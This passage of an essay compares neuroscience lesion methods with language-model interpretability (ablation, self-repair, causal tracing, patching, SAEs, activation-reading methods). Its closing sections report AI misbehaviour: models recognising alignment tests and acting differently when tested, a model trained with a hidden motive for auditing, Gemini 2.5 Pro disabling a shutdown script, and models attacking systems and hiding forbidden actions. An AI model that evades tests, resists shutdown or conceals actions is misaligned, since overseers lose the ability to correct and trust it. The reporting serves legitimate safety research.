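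A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that a centre on each side of the midbrain turns the animal towards the opposite side. Each centre receives 6 units of excitation from the cortex on its own side and 4 from elsewhere, and each suppresses the other by half of its own activity. With both sides intact, the left centre's activity $L$ and the right centre's activity $R$ satisfy

$$L = 10 - \tfrac{1}{2}R, \qquad R = 10 - \tfrac{1}{2}L$$

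and neither can fall below zero.

| Damage | Left centre | Right centre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Left cortex | 0 | 10 |
| Left cortex and right centre | 4 | removed |

The left centre can work without the left visual cortex if the right centre is not suppressing it. A researcher who saw only the effect of the first lesion would wrongly conclude that the animal needs that cortex to respond to things on its right.

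Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, studied the problem on a larger scale by simulating damage to a network based on the known connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. They calculated where activity would decrease, then applied each of the usual inferences from lesions to functions. Each inference, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain* (Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues, 2009), which reports a similar simulation, emphasises that a lesion's effects depend sensitively, and often unpredictably, on its location.

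Young and colleagues could still use lesions to work out which structures contributed to which functions in a simple network that reproduced orienting behaviour, including its paradoxical recovery. They needed to know how the structures were connected, although that knowledge was not enough by itself. Interpretability researchers are better placed here than neurologists, because they have every connection in the model.

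### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017) showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* that complete access does not solve the problem by itself. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so they could check their conclusions against how it actually works. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

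Jonas and Kording disabled a simulated microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of a few hundred more stopped only one or two of the games. By the usual reasoning, a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong has the function of running Donkey Kong.

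No transistor is specialised for a game. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game may happen to need an operation that the others do not use while starting. Recording was also misleading, because Jonas and Kording singled out transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen but which had no direct role in setting it.

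The lesions correctly showed that those transistors are necessary for Donkey Kong to start. The mistake is to assume that the experimenter's categories match the chip's operations. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Lashley's mazes also failed to isolate a single operation if, as Hunter argued, rats use several senses to run them.

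Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains, which are far more redundant and can reorganise after damage. Brain areas may also be more specialised than parts of this chip. But a language model resembles the chip in that researchers usually test it on tasks they defined themselves, such as choosing the right verb form, and the model may not divide its work that way.

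### When later layers make up for a loss

Redundancy creates the opposite problem, because removing an important part may have little effect. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues note that damage to one side of the brain often does little, while damage to both sides can be catastrophic, even when the total amount of damage is the same. They found the same difference in a distributed network.

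Language models also compensate for damage, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small did. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind reported a more general version, which they called the Hydra effect. When they removed one attention layer, a later layer often partly compensated. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found such self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, varied a great deal between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected.

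Some of this repair requires no backup component. Before a model produces its output, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the first number is the evidence for the right answer. The stream has a length of 5, so rescaling it to a length of 1 makes the evidence 3/5, or 0.6. Removing a head that contributed (1, 1) leaves (2, 3), which has a length of about 3.6, so the rescaled evidence is about 0.55. The removal cuts the original evidence by a third but the rescaled evidence by only about 8%.

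$$\text{old scale: } \frac{2}{5} = 0.40, \qquad \text{new scale: } \frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+3^2}} \approx 0.55$$

The head's direct contribution was 0.2, but removing it lowers the evidence by only 0.05. This is because the stream is now shorter, so everything left in it counts for more, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda identified this rescaling as one source of self-repair, along with small groups of MLP neurons that respond to the removal.

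Researchers can separate these effects in a model by removing the head while holding later components at their normal values, much as Kamath and colleagues did with attention patterns. They cannot fix the activity of the rest of an animal's brain in this way. Models also do not relearn after an ablation unless someone retrains them, whereas the brain may reorganise over weeks.

The effect of removing activity also depends on what replaces it. If an MLP neuron's activation is usually between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes the small variation that carries information, but it also removes a constant value that later layers may rely on. Later components then fail because they receive unfamiliar input, which resembles diaschisis. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on another prompt, reduces this problem.

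### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method of locating facts in a language model by restoring activity. They first run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal activity. They then run it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer outputs "Seattle". Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore the saved activity at one layer and position. If the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and the restoration raises it to 0.5, the score for that layer and position is the increase, 0.4.

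The highest scores for MLP layers were in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng's team then made the model give a different answer by changing the weights of a single MLP layer in this region. They seemed to have found where the model stores the fact.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in 2023 by comparing each layer's tracing score with how well editing worked there. The score was almost no help in predicting the best layer to edit. Knowing which layer the researchers had edited predicted an edit's success much better than the score did. Even when the team designed an edit that closely matched the tracing procedure, the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing score.

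Causal tracing could still be right about where the model retrieves a fact, despite this result. Tracing identifies activity that is enough to restore the right answer in a damaged run, while editing requires weights that can override the usual answer when changed. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can overpower information from another. A successful edit therefore does not show that the fact was stored at the edited site.

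In 2025 Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found an even clearer example. They searched for the best edits to a small set of attention heads that a localization method had picked out. These edits worked well, but so did the best edits to heads chosen at random. Without that comparison, the first result would have looked like strong evidence of localization.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

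Patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. If researchers copy only the activity along one direction and the output changes, they may conclude that this direction carries the relevant information. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 how this conclusion can be wrong.

A hypothetical network has two hidden units. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network uses this unit. The second determines the output but is normally 0. The activity is therefore (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, and the output is 0 in both cases.

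Now patch along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activity with the concept has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, and the activity without it has $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Replacing the second value with the first adds $\sqrt{2}$ times the direction, which is (1, 1):

$$(-1,\,0) + (1,\,1) = (0,\,1)$$

The second unit is now on, and the output has changed from 0 to 1. The diagonal direction seems to carry the concept to the output, although the network never uses the concept. Copying the complete activity would have given (1, 0) and left the output at 0.

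Makelov's team found such directions in real language models, including one doing the task with Mary and John. They also argued that edits to facts can similarly succeed by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use for the fact. That would help explain why Hase's team found so little connection between tracing and editing.

In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had developed methods of searching for such directions, argued in reply that the formal definition of the illusion also covers explanations most people would accept. They also argued that the examples in real models resulted from how Makelov's team had trained and tested the directions. Neither side thinks researchers should stop patching directions. In the two-unit network, copying the complete activity is enough to expose the problem, and testing a direction on new kinds of prompts can reveal other problems.

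The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, argues that neuroscientists should worry about these illusions too. Neuroscientists have fewer ways to detect them because they cannot copy the complete state of one brain into another. The essay also notes that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the circuit's size. A circuit of 20 parts has about a million combinations of parts to silence.

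### Lesions that remove a direction

Researchers have recently begun to compare localization methods on common tests. In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores methods on how well they find circuits and the variables a model uses. The best method for finding variables used labelled examples to search for directions, while SAE features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activations.

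Directions also changed the verdict in Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They argue that researchers have often tested for double dissociations in the wrong units. Suppose that one task uses a signal $a$, another uses a signal $b$, and two model neurons each carry a mixture:

$$h_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

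Later layers can recover $a$ by adding the two activities and $b$ by subtracting them. Removing either model neuron halves both signals, so neither ablation separates the tasks. But removing the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ eliminates $a$ and leaves $b$ intact, while removing the perpendicular direction eliminates $b$ and leaves $a$ intact.

Saha and colleagues looked for such directions in small networks trained on 11 tasks modelled on animal experiments. They compared two tasks, one that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Earlier work had found that one type of network develops separate groups of units for different tasks and another type does not. In the table, a higher score means that removing the parts assigned to each task produced a clearer double dissociation.

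| Parts removed | Networks with separate groups of units | Networks without them |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at other angles allowed | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the second type of network, removing units gave no double dissociation, but removing directions gave a fairly clear one. This is good evidence that two functions can be separable even when ablating single units fails to separate them. It is less clear how often such directions exist, because these two tasks share no computational requirements and should be among the easiest to separate.

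The evidence from language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues found one set of directions in which sentences with similar grammar lie close together, and another in which sentences with similar meanings do. Sorting single units into two groups separated grammar from meaning much less well. The abstract describes the separation as a result of ablation, but the main experiments test only which sentences lie close together. They show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that removing the first set of directions would disrupt the model's use of grammar and leave its use of meaning intact.

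Fedorenko's group found no part of the brain's language network that responds to grammar alone. This may be partly because grammar and word meaning are separate directions in the activity of the same neurons. A stroke could not reveal such a separation, because an injury cannot remove a direction while leaving every cell alive.

A month later, Hu and colleagues proposed a general procedure for reasoning from such experiments. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, checking that the system uses the information found there, and then asking what operation the part performs. Researchers would then ask how the parts depend on one another and what stays the same across training runs and models. Hu and colleagues also recommend asking at every stage how much the answer depends on the method of measurement.

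While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its frontal cortex show activity that predicts the movement. The two sides might maintain this activity independently, back each other up, or need each other. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either side can therefore maintain the pattern and restore it in the other, which no single lesion would have shown.

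The paper contains no new experiments and does not specify how much evidence is enough at each stage. Its most useful advice is to state what operation a part is supposed to perform, then predict what disturbing it should and should not change. For example, if a transistor belongs to an adder, removing it should corrupt sums in every program that uses that adder. A transistor thought to be specific to Donkey Kong would fail this test if removing it also disrupted another program that needed the same sums.

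### What each result licenses

- If an ablation impairs a behaviour, the rest of the system could not produce that behaviour normally without the part under those conditions. The result does not identify what the part computes. If nothing changes, the part may still contribute when the system is intact.
- If stimulating a part produces a behaviour, there is a route from that part to the behaviour. To show that the system normally uses the route, researchers also need evidence from activity within its natural range.
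- If two lesions produce a double dissociation, and each damaged system outperforms the other at one task, the tasks probably depend on the two parts to different degrees. Effects elsewhere in the system could still be responsible, and neither part need be devoted to its task.

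## Is feature-based interpretability at a similar turning point?

Neuroscientists have changed their minds about localization several times. In the clearest cases, the old unit of explanation failed a test that its defenders accepted, a new method let them measure a different unit, and researchers kept using the old unit in a narrower role.

The idea that the cerebral hemispheres work as one undivided organ went through all of this. Its defenders relied on animal experiments themselves, so they could hardly dismiss Fritsch and Hitzig's, and electric current also let physiologists map small areas. A narrower claim survived, that the tissue within one area can share a function, and Lashley's results on brightness still support it.

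The shift from single neurons to populations fits these marks less well. The idea of the grandmother cell fell out of favour because it was too vague, not because anyone refuted it. A field can evidently change its unit of analysis without a decisive test, so the marks are a rough guide, and historians can identify them only with hindsight.

### How the marks apply to models

| Old unit | Failed a test its defenders accepted | Another unit became measurable | Survived with a narrower role |
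|---|---|---|---|
| Single MLP neurons (superposition) | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Learned features (superposition) | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Single heads (attention superposition) | No | Partly | Partly |
| One site for a fact or behaviour (distributed circuits) | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Superposition has two rows in the table because it was the reason researchers stopped using MLP neurons as their unit of analysis, and doubts about it are now a reason to question learned features.

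The evidence against MLP neurons looked decisive in 2023, partly because it came from researchers who had hoped to interpret them. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's attempt to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, recalls that about 1.7 percent were interpretable by the most generous measure. Sparse autoencoders then gave researchers another unit to measure. But the neuron test had also depended on GPT-4's skill at writing explanations and on an old model, and better tests in 2026 restored much of neurons' credibility as units of analysis. Shone and Dunlap note that most tools still use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations, and that few use neurons.

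Learned features have failed one test that some of their defenders chose. Google DeepMind's team predicted that a detector built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but this mostly turned out to be false. Other defenders never accepted detection as the right test, because they value features for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. Features are still used for that, and in June 2026 Anthropic was still publishing work on new kinds of SAE. Researchers have proposed several alternative units, including MLP neurons, parts of the weights and directions tied to words, but none has become the standard replacement.

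No test has shown that the attention head is the wrong unit. Luger and colleagues said in advance what evidence would convince them of attention superposition, but they had not found that evidence in a real language model. Division of labour among heads could explain the results from transcoders that mix heads. The proposed replacements also have difficulty reproducing heads' attention patterns, so the head remains the default unit.

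The clearest failure concerns the localization of facts. Meng's team had cited successful edits as support for causal tracing, so it was hard for them to object when Hase and colleagues tested the method with edits and it did badly. Researchers can now use attribution graphs to measure circuits with many parts, but for most prompts the resulting explanation is still unsatisfying. Some claims of localization may still hold up, such as those about the Qwen neurons for individual people or things.

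### A feature dictionary is localist too

When researchers moved from neurons to features, they stopped expecting each neuron to represent one concept but still hoped to find a set of directions that each would. The resulting account is distributed across neurons but local at the level of features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one dictionary entry with one meaning, much as Konorski's gnostic unit was one cell for one thing.

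The best argument for comparing feature-based interpretability with neuroscience is that a shared assumption, rather than carelessness, explains why similar difficulties arose in both. Physiologists found that some cells thought to represent one person also responded to another, and researchers using dictionary learning found feature splitting and absorption. Both groups had assumed that the system's activity divides into separate items that can be listed, but it seems to do so only in part.

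When lists of specialised neurons could not explain enough, some neuroscientists turned to the shape of a whole population's activity. Interpretability researchers have taken small steps in that direction, such as describing the circle for days of the week and the curve that tracks the length of a line. If the parallel holds, more explanations will describe shapes like these, with features as labels for places on them. That is still a guess, since most published circuits consist of separate features or neurons.

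The two fields also use many of the same tools. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, observes that machine-learning researchers who don't borrow neuroscientists' methods often reinvent them. Using the same methods leads both fields to the same mistakes. A physiologist with one electrode favours cells that respond clearly, and an interpretability researcher with thousands of features is likely to publish the ones that make a good story.

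### What transformers lack

The first argument against the comparison is that artificial networks are far easier to study than brains, as Chris Olah argued in a 2021 note comparing the two fields. Researchers can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, read the strength of every connection, and intervene wherever they choose. Any number of groups can study the same network. If they run it twice on the same text, they get the same activations, whereas a neuron responds slightly differently each time and an animal learns, tires or dies.

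Access of this kind helps researchers correct errors faster. Hunter objected to Lashley's mazes in 1930, but Thomas and Weir didn't repeat the key experiment until 45 years later. Interpretability researchers took six years to reject MLP neurons and then largely accept them again. However, Jonas and Kording had complete access to a microprocessor and still reached wrong conclusions about what its transistors were for, so researchers with full access can still ask the wrong questions, even though they can't blame missing data for their errors.

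The meaning of "place" differs as well. Connections in a brain take up space, use energy and cause delays, so it is cheaper for neurons that communicate a lot to be close together. This is one reason why the cortex has areas and columns that an anatomist can map. An MLP neuron has no neighbours. The layer's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the vector it writes. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so someone could shuffle all the neurons in a layer, together with their weights, without changing anything the model does. If neurons for related concepts sat next to each other in the list, that would tell us nothing about how they work. Broca's question about which fold of the cortex a function occupies has no counterpart within a layer, though it makes sense to ask which layer a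 function is in.

The residual stream is stranger still. Suppose we rotate the whole stream by a matrix $R$, so that each vector $x$ becomes $Rx$, and adjust every set of weights $W$ that reads from it to $WR^{T}$. Then

$$(WR^{T})(Rx) = Wx$$

because $R^{T}$ undoes the rotation. If we rotate everything that writes to the stream as well, and the model's rescaling treats all coordinates alike, every reading and every output stays the same. No experiment on the model's behaviour could reveal which coordinates were the original ones. In a brain, by contrast, a population's activity always belongs to actual cells. So the dispute over whether neurons or directions are the better unit arises for brains and for MLP layers, but for the stream it has only one possible answer.

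Interpretability also differs from neuroscience in that its object of study keeps changing. The human brain hardly changed between Gall and Kanwisher, so neuroscientists changed their minds because they had learned something new about it. Cammarata, however, found readable units in the last layer of InceptionV1 only after retraining it with later improvements to its design, and the language models in the 2026 studies have gated MLPs, which older designs such as GPT-2 XL lacked. The return to neurons is therefore partly a correction of old mistakes and partly a discovery about new models. The next architecture could again change how readable individual neurons are.

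These differences make the comparison with neuroscience less useful for predicting how interpretability will develop, but they weaken it much less as a warning. Researchers who can repeat an experiment exactly can still pick flattering examples, and inferring a function from an ablation is no safer in a system without anatomy.

### Weather, molecules and levels of explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise mechanistic interpretability on the grounds that language models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak connections produce behaviour that no single part displays. People who study such systems usually start from large-scale patterns. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the air, and psychologists rarely explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

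They support this with an argument about compression. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a kilobyte long, about a billion times smaller. If a model could be compressed that much, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller one. Compression also discards rare cases first, and these are often dangerous.

This argument counts against a short explanation of everything a model does, but few researchers expect one. A doctor can explain a fever without explaining the whole body, and an attribution graph only needs to cover one answer. The point about rare cases is stronger. "Starts with L" can be a good short description of a feature that fails on "lion", but someone reading that description wouldn't learn about the exception.

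Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one unit of BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent".

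Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative is representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to large-scale properties such as honesty, then amplify or suppress them. This method is top-down but not fully distributed, because a single direction for honesty is as local in its own basis as a dictionary feature. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep much of their behaviour after losing whole layers, and infer that individual components matter less than their organisation. This is weak evidence, because self-repair can hide the contribution of a removed part.

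The Transmitter's essay is pessimistic about both fields. It treats a causal explanation as a set of predictions that still hold after someone intervenes. For example, the drug L-DOPA eases Parkinson's symptoms and can also cause headaches. A program might predict from a patient's headaches that the symptoms have eased, but curing the headaches would not change the symptoms. A summary of a network's activity in a few dimensions can fail similarly if it matches the network's behaviour on familiar data but not on new data. The essay suggests that neuroscientists keep using unreliable tools mainly because they have no better ones.

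The essay's warning that interpretability could require exponentially many experiments applies only to the worst case. Trained models may be easier to interpret, just as many scheduling problems are easy in practice although the general problem is hard. The small, testable circuits for verb agreement are some evidence for this, at least for simple tasks.

Other researchers choose the level of explanation to suit its purpose, including Williams and colleagues for models and Barack and Krakauer for brains. This seems the most sensible of these positions, but it leaves out how the levels constrain one another. In Makelov's two-unit network, for example, only someone who looked at the units could see that the diagonal direction was misleading. A high-level description can be adequate, but when it turns out to be wrong, researchers need the lower-level details to find out why.

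### Reading activations as words

Two methods from 2026 describe a model's state in ordinary words without first training a dictionary of features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of them, the Jacobian lens. It identifies the words that a given activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

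The method nudges the residual stream at one layer and measures how the final layer changes in response. For a small nudge the relationship is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. The researchers average this matrix over a thousand prompts, over the positions $t$ where the nudge occurs, and over every later position $t'$ that it can affect:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

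To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns a vector into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

The averaging distinguishes a general tendency from an effect that happens to appear in one context. In this made-up example, the numbers measure how two directions affect the model's score for "rabbit".

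| Direction | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Direction A has the largest effect in any single text, but its effects cancel out across texts, so direction B, not direction A, would count as a direction for "rabbit".

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted. As it did, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The J-space is their name for the activations that can be built by combining a few of these word directions. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing anything down. On its own, this one-way result could just mean that such reasoning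 is easier to disrupt, which is the problem that led Teuber to ask for double dissociations. But Gurnee and colleagues also found that these directions connect with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do, which is harder to explain that way.

The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory on which the brain has many specialised processors and a small shared store that all of them can read. If the comparison is right, neither a purely local nor a purely distributed account describes the model well, because a small set of directions would serve many circuits. The researchers are cautious about the comparison. In the theory, separate processors compete for access to the workspace, which broadcasts back to them in loops. A transformer has no obviously separate processors, and the broadcast they observed happens in a single pass through the layers.

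Like a dictionary in the older approach, the J-space has more directions than the stream has dimensions, and it assumes that only a few are strongly active at once. The main difference is that each direction belongs to a token, which serves as its label. Researchers therefore don't have to guess a feature's meaning from examples, but the lens is limited to concepts that a single token can name. The readouts are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In October, Anthropic reported preliminary results from an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts.

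The lens has also helped revive interest in MLP neurons. Shone and Dunlap used it to read what each neuron adds to the residual stream, and chose neurons for safety tests partly on that basis. Using these neurons, they found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

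$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

SAEs and NLAs are both trained to make the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to the original activation $h$. An SAE has to reconstruct the activation from a few active features, and an NLA has to reconstruct it from a passage of text. NLA training does not directly reward the text for being true or readable, but in three Claude models the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

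Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how researchers used the method in safety tests. In one test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, the descriptions of its activations showed signs that it recognised a test 16 percent of the time, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26 percent on a standard set of programming problems and below 1 percent in real conversations. The low figure for real conversations makes it unlikely that the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, reports suspicion regardless of the input. But the verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation that the text looks artificial even if Claude makes no use of that fact.

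The researchers also trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive, which led to dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor had to find the motive without access to the training data that produced it. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3 percent using other tools. NLA output can also include false details, such as a reference to a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. NLAs also require a lot of compute, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe.

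NLA descriptions do not show where in the model the things they describe are represented. A sentence about suspicion, for example, does not identify the heads, MLP neurons or directions that carry the suspicion, or show that later parts of the model use it. If researchers come to rely on such descriptions, they will leave the question of localization unanswered.

### Why the laboratories changed course

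In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first. Some of its reasons concern the field's results, and others concern changes in AI.

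The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it measured progress badly, because nobody knew how much a slightly smaller reconstruction error mattered. Features did poorly both at detecting harmful requests and at making models forget things. The researchers see no sign that the reconstruction error will go away. They also list superposition across layers and self-repair after ablation among the obstacles to a complete account. They still think SAEs are powerful for discovering the unexpected, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

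The reasons about AI would have applied even if features had worked well. Models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating for its own sake, such as cheating on tasks and recognising when they were being tested. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it could tell they were tests. When a team there subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. This case is therefore both a sign of urgency and a disappointment for features.

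In another investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They never needed to look inside the model, so the investigation provides no evidence about how the model's functions are arranged.

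Anthropic made its own change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes a move away from decomposing models into parts and towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It explains the change differently, starting with the needs of current safety work. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

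We can separate the two kinds of reason by asking whether a laboratory would have made the same change if features had worked as hoped. DeepMind probably would not have lowered the priority of SAEs in March 2025, because its SAE-based detectors would have beaten the alternatives. Anthropic would still have faced the same incidents and worries about hidden reasoning, but it could have used its features to deal with them. So Anthropic's change is weaker evidence against features than DeepMind's. It is still some evidence, because a team close to a complete account of its models would have had a strong reason to finish it.

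Expectations had fallen before either laboratory's announcement. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarised its message by saying that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". Nanda and colleagues made a weaker claim in their own post, where they could not rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time and wanted it to continue as one of several approaches.

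Readers who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about whether the change was wise. A long-standing critic of the field called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another reader feared that choosing projects for their expected impact would drive out the curiosity behind great discoveries, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have justified their work in advance. Someone else replied that nearly all progress comes from small practical steps.

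*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods for looking inside a model take more resources than methods that don't, yet have to compete with them, so the methods that survive will be those that win, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. On this view, NLAs fail as explanations because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and they fail as monitors because the sentence may be made up. The objection is fair for tasks like detecting harmful requests, where understanding is optional, but less so for the hidden-motive test, because an auditor can hardly pass it without learning something true about the model.
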